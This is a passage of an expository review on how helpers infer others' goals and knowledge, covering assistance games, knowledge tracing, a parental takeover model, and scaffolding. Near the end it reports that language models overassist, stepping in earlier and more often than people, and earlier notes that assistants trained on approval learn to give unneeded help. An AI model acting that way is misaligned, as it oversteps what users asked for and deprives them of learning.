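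The father can also learn from what his daughter doesn't do. If the box has an open side and she ignores it to keep working the latch, she is probably more interested in the latch than in the toy.

### Toddlers who help

Children start to act on other people's goals very early. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 infants aged 18 months in situations where an adult was struggling. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into closed cabinet doors with his arms full of magazines. Each of the ten tasks had a control version with the same objects but no problem to solve. In one control, the adult threw the marker on the floor on purpose.

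In six of the ten tasks, the infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when the adult had a problem than in control versions where he didn't. This difference makes it unlikely that they simply enjoyed picking up markers or opening doors. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once, usually within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

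In one of the six tasks, a spoon fell through a hole in a box and the adult tried to reach it through the hole, unaware of a flap on the side. The infants opened the flap and got the spoon out, which meant pursuing his goal by a method he wasn't using.

The study doesn't show that infants calculate anything like the table above. An outstretched arm is an easy cue, and three young chimpanzees given similar tests also helped reliably when a person was reaching for something, but not reliably with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that both species are willing to help but differ in how well they can tell what help someone needs.

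### Telling help from hindrance

To recognize that someone else is helping, an observer has to infer two goals at once. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to this case by giving one agent a reward that depends on another's:

R(helper) = ρ × expected R(other) − cost of the helper's action

The number ρ measures how much the first agent cares about the second. If ρ is positive, the agent is a helper, which gains when the other does well and will accept some loss to bring that about. A negative ρ makes it a hinderer, which gains when the other does badly. Many different actions, such as pushing, fetching or opening doors, can count as help because the equation doesn't specify any particular action.

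Twenty adults watched clips of a large figure and a small one moving around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. In one clip, the large figure moved a boulder out of the small one's way and later pushed it onto the flower. The viewers judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. Ullman and colleagues compared their inverse planning model with a rival that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. Both models did about equally well at distinguishing social goals from interest in an object. For telling helping from hindering, the inverse planning model correlated with the viewers' judgments at 0.73 and the cue model at 0.44. The cue model also did badly when the researchers fitted it to mazes without a movable boulder and tested it on mazes with one.

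The model's classification differed from the viewers' judgment in one case. The small figure was about to reach the flower on its own when the large one came up behind, pushed it once and wandered off. Viewers saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small figure would have reached the flower anyway, so a real helper would not have bothered to push. If people generally judge helpers as these viewers did, they will give credit for unneeded help, and an assistant that learns from their approval will learn to offer it.

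The equation also measures the other person's good only by the reward that person is pursuing now. If the girl wants the toy and her father's ρ is large, then under the equation he should open the box immediately.

### Machines that don't know the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that faces the father's problem. Its model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the action each player takes and a parameter θ representing what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human.

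A robot that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and adopted the reward it inferred would be a poor helper. After watching people in the morning, it would infer that they want coffee and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and learning more about that reward helps it do so.

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants has a reason to watch and ask questions, even if its designers never tell it to. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants her report shortened and a 40% chance that she wants it reworded. Doing the right job is worth 10, doing the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the time and annoyance. Acting on the best guess has an expected value of 6, while asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure, guessing would be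 worth 9.5, and it should act without asking. Watching her edit the first paragraph might show what she wants with less time and annoyance than a question would. An assistant that is completely certain never has a reason to watch or ask, even when it is wrong.

The human also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she were working alone, she should make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

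Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to inform it than from efficient ones. It did best when it assumed that the human makes some mistakes, because many different preferences can lead to the same perfect path. The simulations involved no people, but people in the grid experiments by Ho and colleagues did give up efficiency to make their goals clear.

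An assistance game reduces to a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state, so it becomes very hard to solve as the number of possible goals grows. Earlier work mostly used about ten goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a method that handles roughly 10^400 possible goals in a Minecraft building task, where each goal is a structure the player might have in mind.

Words are evidence about goals as well, and they fit into the same equation:

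P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(words | actions, goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A man who has set out flour and eggs asks his helper for "the big one". His words could refer to a knife, a pot or a bowl, but the flour and eggs make a bowl much more likely. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that makes this kind of inference, using a language model to estimate how probable an instruction would be under each plan the person might have. An assistant in a chat window often has only the words, so it should need to ask what the person means more often than a helper who can see the kitchen.

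### Estimating what a learner knows

A father who is sure that his daughter wants a box open still has to work out whether she knows how to open it. People's actions are an unreliable guide to what they know. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, point out that people often don't find out what they don't know when doing so takes too much effort, and often check what they already know when checking is easy. An office worker who asks an assistant for a formula may not know it, or may only want to save some typing.

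Tutoring software has a standard method for inferring what a learner knows, called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Albert Corbett introduced it in the 1990s with John Anderson, who also developed rational analysis. It assumes that a learner either has mastered a skill or hasn't, and it tracks the probability of mastery using four numbers. In one example, the prior probability of mastery is 0.4. A learner who has the skill still answers wrongly with probability 0.1, and one who lacks it guesses correctly with probability 0.2. After each problem, a learner who lacked the skill acquires it with probability 0.1.

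Suppose a girl gets one fraction problem right. The program first applies Bayes' rule:

P(mastered | correct) = (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the problem, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. If she gets the problem wrong, Bayes' rule gives 0.04 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.08, and the chance of learning raises this to about 0.17.

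| Answers so far | Estimated probability of mastery |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.775 |
| Right, right | 0.95 |
| Right, wrong | 0.37 |
| Wrong | 0.17 |
| Wrong, right | 0.53 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.12 |

A learner who fails and then succeeds gets a higher estimate than one who succeeds and then fails, because she may have learned the skill in between. The learning rate also keeps the estimate above zero. With these numbers, the estimate settles near 0.11 if she keeps getting problems wrong.

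The method becomes unreliable when the learner has help that the program doesn't know about. If the girl can copy her brother's answers, her chance of being right without the skill is closer to 0.9 than to 0.2. At 0.9, Bayes' rule gives 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4, the same as the prior, so a correct answer is no evidence of mastery. A program that still assumed 0.2 would wrongly raise its estimate that she has the skill.

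### Finding out what the learner believes instead

A learner who lacks a skill usually has some other idea of how the task works, which knowledge tracing can't represent. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) gives the example of a student who says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5. This student multiplied the numerators but kept the common denominator, as one would when adding. Another student might multiply correctly but, when adding, add the denominators as well as the numerators, so that 1/3 + 1/3 becomes 2/6. Both get some fraction problems wrong, but they need different examples.

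The teaching program ATOM starts with a list of possible misconceptions. It picks the one that best explains the student's answers so far, then chooses the next example that should most increase the student's belief in the correct rule. With simulated students, it taught faster than a program that guessed the misconception at the start and never revised the guess. Human students also learned more from it than from randomly chosen examples. The human test was fairly easy for the program, though, because the right misconception was sure to be on its list. The students were working out what a made-up function did, and the researchers had given them the misconception through a misleading hint.

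Many tasks don't produce answers that a program can mark right or wrong. In *Inferring Learners' Knowledge From Their Actions* (2015), Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths ran inverse planning with the known and unknown parts exchanged. The observer knows the person's goal and infers what the person believes about how actions work:

P(belief | actions, goal) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief)

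In terms of a Markov decision process, the observer infers the transition function that the learner believes, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the latch on the box slides sideways, and the girl keeps pulling it up. Her father thinks she would pull up with probability 0.8 if she believed that the latch lifts, and 0.2 if she knew that it slides. If he starts at even odds, one upward pull raises the probability he assigns to her having the misconception to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. He learned fairly little about her skill from two failed tugs when he counted only success and failure, but he can use their direction to decide to show her that the latch slides.

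In two laboratory experiments, Rafferty and colleagues' model inferred people's beliefs roughly as accurately as human observers did. The researchers also used it to give feedback while people were still working, and applied it to data from an existing educational game. Like ATOM, it depends on someone listing the possible beliefs in advance, and its inferences will be wrong when the learner's goal isn't the one it assumes. For example, it would wrongly attribute a misconception to a girl who pulls the latch up because she likes the noise.

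A teacher can also find out what a student knows by asking. *Ask or Tell* (2020) models teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the hidden state is the student's knowledge. The teacher can ask a question to learn about that state or give an instruction to change it. Each question takes time away from instruction, so a teacher should ask when the answer could change what she teaches next.

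### Where human helpers go wrong

People track what learners believe at least sometimes, though they can misjudge it. In the brain-imaging study *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (2023), activity in teachers' social-processing regions varied with how strongly learners believed the correct answer.

In *When teaching breaks down* (a 2018 conference paper, expanded into a journal article in 2023), Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave adults a simple teaching task. The adults were highly confident that they had taught well, but the learners didn't get the idea. The researchers compared the teachers' choices with a formal model of a rational teacher and found that the teachers had chosen high-quality examples but had failed to address hypotheses that seemed plausible to someone new to the task.

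This is the problem of concept 3, which the learner has in mind but the teacher has never considered. The teacher can't fix it by choosing examples more carefully, because her examples already suit the learner she imagines. She needs evidence from the real learner, such as a wrong answer. She can't use her confidence to detect the problem, because it comes from the same mistaken picture.

Other teachers don't consider the learner's beliefs at all. Harootonian and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, studied when people mentalize, meaning that they reason about what the learner knows, and when they fall back on simpler rules. A learner moves down through a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and one path that the learner took, and can reveal one connection.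 The best choice maximizes

U(x) = Σ P(K | path) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

where K is a set of connections the learner might know, x is the connection to reveal, and V is the most reward that the learner can collect with that knowledge. The teacher infers K from the path by inverse planning, then works out how much each possible lesson would help.

In a simplified version, a walker can go left to a hut with 1 coin and then to another with 1 coin, or right to a hut with 8 coins and then to one with 9. She can stop at any hut. She goes left and collects 2 coins. A teacher who looks only for large rewards will show her the path between the 8-coin and 9-coin huts. That lesson adds nothing, because she evidently doesn't know how to reach the 8-coin hut, or she would have gone there. A teacher who shows her the way from the start to the 8-coin hut raises her total to at least 8, and to 17 if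 she already knows the path to the next hut. If there is an even chance that she knows it, this lesson adds 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 coins on average.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' teaching with results from human participants. Some participants taught as if they were reasoning about the learner, and others followed simpler rules such as pointing to large rewards. Their scores fell into two clusters. Participants who had practiced on networks where the reward rule happened to work relied on it more, and did worse when it stopped working.

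Before each practice lesson, some participants got a prompt to mark three connections that they thought the learner might not know. They taught better than participants who got no prompt, and the benefit lasted into a test without it. Other participants got a prompt to mark three connections to high-value points, which pushed them toward the reward rule and could lower their scores. The helpful prompt gave no new information about the learner, so many of these teachers were evidently able to work out what the learner didn't know but hadn't been doing it. Mentalizing takes effort, and a busy parent or teacher may reasonably save it for cases where a simple rule is likely to fail. The prompt may not help Aboody's teachers much, though, because people can't mark an idea that hasn't occurred to them.

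### What actions can't settle

Baker and colleagues observe that an infinite number of goals could explain any behavior. More careful observation doesn't always narrow them down. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate the limit for a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. For the first of two possible shapes, the next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. If the robot starts with belief b in the first shape and the person puts a block at the side, the robot's new belief can't exceed

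2b ÷ (1 + b)

no matter how rational it takes the person to be. The girl's first step across the tiles has the same limit. With b = 1/2, that one step can't raise her father's belief in the ball above two-thirds, however rational he takes her to be, though further steps ahead can. If b is below 1/3, the limit is below one half. The robot will then go on to build the second shape, and a person who wants the first one has no move that would stop it.

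The robot can escape this limit by assuming that the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top, which would have been unmistakable, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The same reasoning made a learner certain of concept 1 after seeing a. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where both players can independently match each goal to a different action. Other researchers worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fisac answer that it will at least respond more readily to what the person does. Their answer is convincing when someone is directing a robot, but it doesn't apply to a child absorbed in a latch, who isn't trying to communicate with anyone.

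Suppose the girl says that she wants the toy. Her father now knows her goal and, from the way she pulls, her misconception about the latch. He could open the box, or he could show her that the latch slides and let her do it. In an assistance game, the right choice depends on whether the shared reward includes what she will be able to do next week. The mathematics allows this, but designers usually define the reward by the task. *AssistanceZero*, for example, reports as a success that people needed fewer actions to finish a building with its assistant's help. That measure suits someone who wants a house, but not someone who wants to learn to build. Some researchers avoid the problem by designing assistants that widen a person's options without inferring a goal. A father who does infer the goal still has to decide how much he values her opening the box herself, and he can't learn that by watching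 her reach for the toy.

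## When should a helper step in, and when should they wait?

Once the father has decided how much it matters to him that his daughter opens the box herself, he still has to decide how long to let her try. Each failed attempt takes time and effort and makes the next one look less promising, so at some point a reasonable parent stops waiting. Shachnai and colleagues built their model to find that point. Earlier research had mostly explained takeovers, in which a helper finishes a task in the learner's place, by parents' traits, such as being anxious or having been raised in a culture that sees children as fragile. In the model, such traits matter because they affect what a parent believes and values. Circumstances matter too, so the same mother may wait on a Saturday but take over on a school morning, when she has less time.

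### The takeover POMDP

The hidden part of the state is the child's skill p, the probability that any single attempt succeeds. It stays the same throughout the task. At each step the parent either lets the child continue or takes over. If the child continues, the attempt succeeds with probability p and the task ends. Otherwise, the parent faces the same choice again with one more failure to consider.

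The rewards and penalty are the same as in the father's earlier calculation. The parent gains r_success if the child finishes alone, or the smaller r_takeover if the parent finishes the job. Each attempt carries a waiting penalty, r_c.

The father in the earlier example considered only two possible levels of skill. Here the parent considers every value of p from 0 to 1 and holds a belief in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value is. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and they work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. The skill that the parent expects, written m below, is

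m = α ÷ (α + β)

Beta(1,1) is a flat curve, so every level of skill is equally plausible and m is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, each failure adds 1 to β, so one failure turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(1,2) and lowers m to 1/3. A success would add 1 to α but also end the task, so the parent only has to count failures while the child is still trying.

The value of letting the child continue is

V_wait(α, β) = −r_c + m × r_success + (1 − m) × V(α, β + 1)

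where V is the larger of V_wait and r_takeover. The last term is the value of the parent's position after one more failure, which depends on the failure after that, and so on. Shachnai and colleagues solve the equation backward. They choose a number of failures so large that the parent would certainly have taken over by then, set V to r_takeover at that point, and work back one failure at a time.

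For example, suppose r_success is 1, r_takeover is 0.45, r_c is 0.1, and the parent starts from Beta(1,1). After four failures, m is 1/6, and another attempt is worth −0.1 + 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.45, or about 0.44. Taking over is worth 0.45, so the parent takes over. After three failures, m is 1/5, and another attempt is worth −0.1 + 1/5 + 4/5 × 0.45 = 0.46, so the parent waits. The calculation runs from the bottom row of the table to the top.

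| Failures so far | Belief | Expected skill | Value of waiting | Value of taking over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 1 | Beta(1,2) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 2 | Beta(1,3) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 3 | Beta(1,4) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 4 | Beta(1,5) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Take over |

Shachnai and colleagues describe the penalty for waiting as applying only when the child fails, but in their equation it applies to every attempt. The numbers here are based on the equation. If the penalty applied only to failures, this parent would wait for a fifth failure before stepping in.

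### A stopping rule

The table has a simple rule behind it. Shachnai and colleagues don't print the rule, but a short derivation gets it from their equation. Suppose the parent plans to allow exactly one more attempt and to take over if it fails. That plan is worth

−r_c + m × r_success + (1 − m) × r_takeover

and it is at least as good as taking over now when

m ≥ r_c ÷ (r_success − r_takeover)

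So the parent should wait as long as the child's expected skill is at least the penalty for an attempt divided by the extra reward for the child's own success. In the example, this threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.18. Expected skill is 0.20 after three failures and 0.17 after four, so the parent should step in after the fourth failure.

The derivation compares taking over now only with allowing one more attempt, although the parent could also plan to allow two more, or ten. A theorem in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the statistician Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, shows why this comparison is enough. In any problem with a last step, a rule that looks one step ahead is the best possible rule if, once it calls for stopping, it would keep doing so whatever happened next. The takeover problem meets this condition because once another attempt isn't worthwhile,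 a further failure only lowers expected skill and makes the next attempt worth even less.

The father in the first example was therefore right to look only one attempt ahead. His threshold was 0.8 ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.2, or 20%. He waited when he gave his daughter a 22% chance, and he should have stepped in when a second failure lowered it to about 19%.

The parent's beliefs and values determine how many failures in a row, t, the parent will allow before taking over. If the child's actual chance of succeeding on each attempt is p, the probability that the child fails t times in a row and the parent takes over is (1 − p)^t. The table gives this probability for p = 1/5.

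| Parent | Threshold | Failures before takeover | Probability of takeover if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.18 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Values the child's success at 1.5 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.13 |
| Starts from Beta(1,3) | 0.18 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Starts from Beta(5,5) | 0.18 | 18 | 0.02 |

The parent who starts from Beta(1,3) behaves like one who has already watched two failures. The last parent starts with the same estimate of skill as the first, 1/2, but is much more certain of it, so each failure changes the estimate less. A parent's patience therefore depends on both the estimate and how certain they are of it.

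The three rewards affect the decision only through the ratio on the right of the rule, so doubling the penalty for waiting has the same effect as halving the extra reward for the child's own success. Someone who only watches a mother fasten her son's shoes can't tell whether she is late for work or thinks he would learn nothing from doing it himself. To find out, a researcher has to vary either the time pressure or the chance to learn while holding the other fixed.

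### Sixty children in hockey clothes

Shachnai and colleagues tested the model at a children's museum in Philadelphia, with 60 parents and their four- and five-year-old children. An experimenter told each pair that they would play a game, but that the child first had to put on hockey gear. The story was meant to keep parents from feeling that the dressing itself was under observation. Parents often take over when preschoolers get dressed, and none of these children had worn hockey gear before. Putting it on involved 11 subtasks, such as holding a shin guard against the leg, fastening its straps and pulling an arm through the loop of the chest guard.

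The researchers measured or varied each of the model's main parts. They measured each subtask's difficulty by the average time 20 other children took to do it alone. To change the value of the child's own success, they gave parents a "fun fact" to read beforehand. Half the parents read that putting on clothes helps children develop skills such as problem-solving and self-confidence, and the other half read that it deepens a child's interaction with the museum. Afterwards, parents rated their child's ability to put on clothes from 1 to 5.

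In a regression, all three factors predicted takeovers on each subtask. Takeovers were less likely when the parent rated the child higher (coefficient −1.06) and when there was a learning note (−0.47), and more likely when the subtask was harder (0.47). Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the effects of rating and difficulty (p < .001), and fairly unlikely to produce the effect of the note (p = .013).

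How these influences combined is better evidence for the model. Harder subtasks led to many more takeovers among parents who thought their child unskilled (coefficient 0.89), but made no detectable difference among those who thought their child highly skilled. The learning note similarly reduced takeovers only among parents with a low opinion of their child's skill, although the evidence that its effect differed between the two groups was borderline (p = .064). The stopping rule explains both patterns. A parent whose estimate is far above the threshold will wait whether the strap is easy or hard, while a stiff buckle or an encouraging note can change the decision of a parent whose estimate is close to it.

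Shachnai and colleagues then compared the full model with three simpler ones. Removing parents' beliefs about skill eliminated the effect of those beliefs, and removing the differences in difficulty eliminated the effect of difficulty, which is almost bound to happen when a model loses an input that the data depend on. The third model simulated a parent who takes over at random, with the same probability throughout. It still produced more takeovers on harder subtasks, presumably because slow subtasks leave more time for a random takeover, so the effect of difficulty alone doesn't show that parents weigh anything. However, real parents responded to the learning note, which the random model could not do. The researchers compared the models by graph and reported no fit statistics.

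The fitted values are hard to accept as measurements of what parents think. The model treats each second as an attempt, so a strap that takes 20 seconds has a success probability of 1/20 per second. In the model, a parent who gave the top rating expects 1/20, one who gave a 4 expects (1/20)², and one who gave a 3 expects (1/20)³, or one chance in 8,000 each second. At that rate, the strap would take more than two hours. The fitted reward for learning was 20, while the reward for finishing the subtask alone was otherwise 1. The equations may still have the right form, since they predict which parents change their behavior and when.

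Counting each second as an attempt also leaves out much of what a parent sees. The model counts the same failure for a girl who has threaded a strap halfway through its buckle as for a girl who is pulling at the wrong end. A parent who can tell a near miss from a misconception has better evidence than the model allows for.

The study itself also has weaknesses. Parents rated their child's skill after the task, so the ratings may partly be an effect of the takeovers. A mother who had just fastened all six straps might rate her son lower because of what she had seen, or to justify what she had done. The families were also wealthy, with a median income of $175,000. Gopnik and colleagues report that parents with lower incomes take over more across several datasets, and researchers are still investigating whether waiting is a greater burden for these parents. Finally, Shachnai and colleagues left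 26 other pairs out of the analysis, ten of them because the child stopped midway, and those may have been the families for whom waiting was the greatest burden.

### What parents think an attempt is worth

The evidence for the learning note goes beyond one regression. *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the larger project that included the hockey families. In a survey, 77 American parents said they took over less on tasks they thought taught their child more, which were mostly academic. In two experiments with 140 participants, describing getting dressed as a chance to learn cut takeovers by nearly half. *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood* (Leonard and Shachnai) reports averages of 8.6 actions without the learning message and 4.4 with it.

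This experiment is the kind of test that rational models of parents need, because parents acted differently when the experimenters changed what parents stood to gain. The intervention is also easy to deliver, since it is just a short note about an everyday chore.

Takeovers fell by about the same amount whether the note described the learning opportunity as big or small, which fits the model less well. Under the stopping rule, parents should wait longer when the reward for the child's own success is bigger. Parents may not have taken the difference in wording seriously, or they may already have been waiting long enough for most children to finish. They may also have inferred from any mention of learning what the researchers hoped to see. This last explanation is less likely because the comparison note also said the child would benefit, but it's still possible.

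### When failed attempts teach something

In the takeover POMDP, the child's skill p is the same on the tenth attempt as on the first, which is strange for a model of parents and children. Learning enters the model only as part of r_success, a single reward for finishing the task. If a girl works at a latch for five minutes and discovers that it slides, but runs out of time, the equation doesn't include what she learned.

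If practice does improve skill, the stopping rule can be wrong. Suppose, with the same rewards as before, that a child has a 10% chance of success on each of the first two attempts, but learns enough from failing twice to have a 60% chance on the third. A parent who looks one attempt ahead compares 10% with the threshold of 18% and takes over immediately, for a value of 0.45. A parent who understands how the child learns works backward from the third attempt and finds that waiting is worth about 0.55. Looking one attempt ahead was safe before only because every failure made the outlook worse, whereas here the second failure improves it.

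An older economic model, from *Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (Lizzeri and Siniscalchi, 2006), includes this kind of learning. In the model, a child learns by doing, and a parent can soften the consequences of the child's mistakes. The parent's help improves the immediate result but distorts the feedback the child learns from, because the child doesn't notice how much the parent contributed to that result.

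Suppose a boy learning to ride a bicycle leans 4 degrees too far to one side. The penalty for a bad lean is the square of the error. On the first day, his mother can hold the bicycle and cancel some of the error. On the second day, he rides alone and sets his new lean halfway between his old one and the one that seemed right on the first day.

| Error his mother cancels | Penalty on day 1 | Lean on day 2 | Penalty on day 2 | Total |
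|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 degrees | 4 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 degrees | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

With full support, the child has a perfect first day but learns nothing from it. With partial support, he learns more slowly than he would alone but has a much easier start, and his total penalty is the lowest of the three. If he rides alone for another day and keeps averaging in what he observes, the totals become about 22 with no support, 17 with partial support and 23 with full support, so full support is now the worst choice. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi prove that the best policy in their model always shelters the child partially.

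The economists also find that how much a parent should shelter a slow learner depends on how much the parent cares about the future. A slow learner gains less from each mistake, which is a reason to shelter him more. But he also needs more experience over his lifetime to correct the same error, which is a reason to shelter him less. The first reason outweighs the second only for parents who discount the future heavily. In the takeover POMDP, by contrast, a less promising child always gets more help. The economists' model is limited too, because the parent in it can neither explain nor demonstrate anything.

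A takeover can also make a child less persistent on the next task. Leonard, Martinez and colleagues report this effect in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), which Shachnai and colleagues cite as evidence that frequent takeovers of age-appropriate tasks reduce persistence as early as age four. The takeover POMDP does not include the next task, so a parent who uses it to decide whether to step in will ignore this harm.

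A modeler could include the harm by lowering r_takeover. If each takeover did 0.2 worth of damage to the child's later persistence, r_takeover in the main example would fall from 0.45 to 0.25, and the parent would wait for six failures instead of four. But the modeler would have to know the damage in advance. Sundar and colleagues go further and model the learner as a planner with her own beliefs, which the caregiver can try to change in ways that will be valuable later. In their example, a parent lets a child lose a game so that the child learns the value of persevering.

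### Helpers who expect too little

A caring parent who is too pessimistic about their child's abilities will still help too much, and many parents do seem too pessimistic. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard (2025), in *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, asked 100 American parents of four- and five-year-olds how much of various tasks their child could do with only spoken guidance. Two of the tasks, putting on hockey clothes and copying designs with blocks, were new to the children. Other children of that age had managed 99% of the dressing and all of the block designs.

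Across all tasks, parents' estimates were about 20 percentage points too low. The gap was larger for practical tasks than for academic ones, and for new tasks than for familiar ones. Parents also expected four- and five-year-olds to need 5.5 minutes for the hockey clothes, but the children took 2.8 minutes on average.

Earlier research had mostly found that parents are accurate about young children's abilities or too optimistic. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard point out that those studies used simple actions, like counting objects or jumping a set number of times, whereas getting dressed has many steps and requires persistence. But nearly every child could do nearly everything in their own tasks, so almost any mistake a parent made would be an underestimate. For familiar tasks, the benchmark was a list of skills compiled by early childhood specialists, and some children may have lacked some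 of those skills.

A second study removed the latter problem by testing 30 parents' own children. Parents again underestimated their children on both new tasks. But children whose parents expected them to do less did take longer to finish. These parents could apparently foresee how much their child would struggle but didn't expect the child to get through it.

Parents with lower opinions of their child also took over more. The correlation was −.52 for dressing, among the same 60 hockey families, and −.28 for puzzles, among 49 other families. Low expectations might cause takeovers, or parents might lower their ratings after seeing a child struggle. Leonard and Shachnai have since tried to separate these possibilities by changing parents' expectations with a cover story. Parents whose expectations they raised took over an average of 9.0 actions, compared with 12.3 and 14.1 in two comparison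 groups. Their project summary gives no sample sizes, so the result is preliminary, but it suggests that expectations affect how much parents take over.

Pessimism is also hard to correct. In the main example, suppose a father starts from Beta(1,5), which gives his daughter a one-in-six chance of success. That is below his threshold, so he opens the box before she has touched it. If she would really succeed on 40% of attempts, letting her try until she managed it would be worth 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 on average, but he gets only 0.45 by opening it himself. The next day he has no new evidence, so he does it again. A father who starts out too optimistic lets his daughter try, sees her fail and lowers his estimate. Even if equal numbers of parents started out too pessimistic and too optimistic, the pessimistic errors would tend to persist.

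Like the pessimistic father, an AI assistant that always supplies the finished formula never observes what the office worker could have done alone. *AI Assistants Overassist* reports that language models step in earlier and more often than people do, and cites work by Steyvers and Mayer on when an AI should stay silent.

A helper can escape this trap by occasionally waiting longer than seems worthwhile, to find out what the learner can do. A parent who will face the same box tomorrow has a reason to do this, because they can use what they learn. The takeover POMDP leaves out this benefit because its task ends with the child's first success, before the parent can use what it revealed.

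The 30 parents who watched their own children had to wait in this way because the researchers had asked them not to intervene. In answer to open questions afterwards, 40% said their child was more competent than they had realized, and 37% said they intended to allow more independence. Parents expressed these intentions minutes after a pleasant surprise, and the study didn't check whether they acted on them at home.

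## How much help should be given, and when should it be withdrawn?

The takeover model gives a parent two choices, to wait or to finish the job, but most real help falls between the two. The father could tell his daughter to look at the side of the latch, point to the part that slides, or slide it halfway and let her finish. Each option gives away more of the solution than the one before. The helper has to decide how much to give away at first and how to give away less as the learner improves.

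### The pyramid task

Psychologists call this kind of temporary support scaffolding, a term that David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced in 1976. They watched a tutor help 30 children aged three, four and five to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. *Aspects of teaching and learning* (Wood, 1986) describes the pyramid as five square levels of decreasing size stacked under a single top block, with each level made of four same-sized blocks joined by pegs and holes. Any peg would fit any hole and any level would sit on any other, so there were many ways to build it wrongly, and four-year-olds couldn't build it alone.

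The tutor tried to let the children work out as much as possible for themselves. Spoken hints came first, and the tutor handled the blocks only when hints weren't enough. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, a list taken from a 1990 book by Barbara Rogoff, gives six functions of this support:

- getting the child interested in the task
- simplifying it, so that the child can manage the parts
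- keeping the child working toward the goal
- pointing out how the child's work differs from what the task needs
- controlling frustration and risk
- demonstrating an ideal version of the step

A helper can simplify a task very discreetly. In *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 lecture, Wood (2021) recalls mothers who rested a hand over a block so that it wouldn't distract their child.

The models of teaching by example cover only some of this help. They explain which demonstration a teacher should choose, but they don't cover actions that convey no information about pyramids, such as putting a hand over a block. The takeover model includes frustration, but only as part of a fixed penalty for each attempt. A helper can lower that penalty by keeping the child cheerful, or raise the chance of success by hiding half the blocks, and either makes it worth waiting longer before taking over.

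Writers often pair scaffolding with the zone of proximal development, an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. Suppose two boys can each place five blocks correctly alone, but with hints one places nine and the other eighteen. They would score the same on a test of independent performance, but their zones are four and thirteen blocks wide. Vygotsky thought measuring the zone was more useful for deciding what to teach than measuring independent performance.

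The zone of proximal development describes a learner, while scaffolding describes what a helper does. According to *Scaffolding* (2012), the two ideas arose separately, forty years apart. A helper can use the zone to judge which tasks are worth helping with and which are still out of reach, but not to decide what to do when a hint fails.

### A rule for adjusting help

Wood and his colleagues wrote a rule for this. They sorted the help a tutor might give a child with the blocks into five levels, according to how much control the tutor takes. At level 1, the tutor only encourages the child to act. At level 2, the tutor says what to look for or do, and at level 3 the tutor also points to the right pieces. At level 4, the tutor sets up the pieces so that one move remains. At level 5, the tutor does the step while the child watches.

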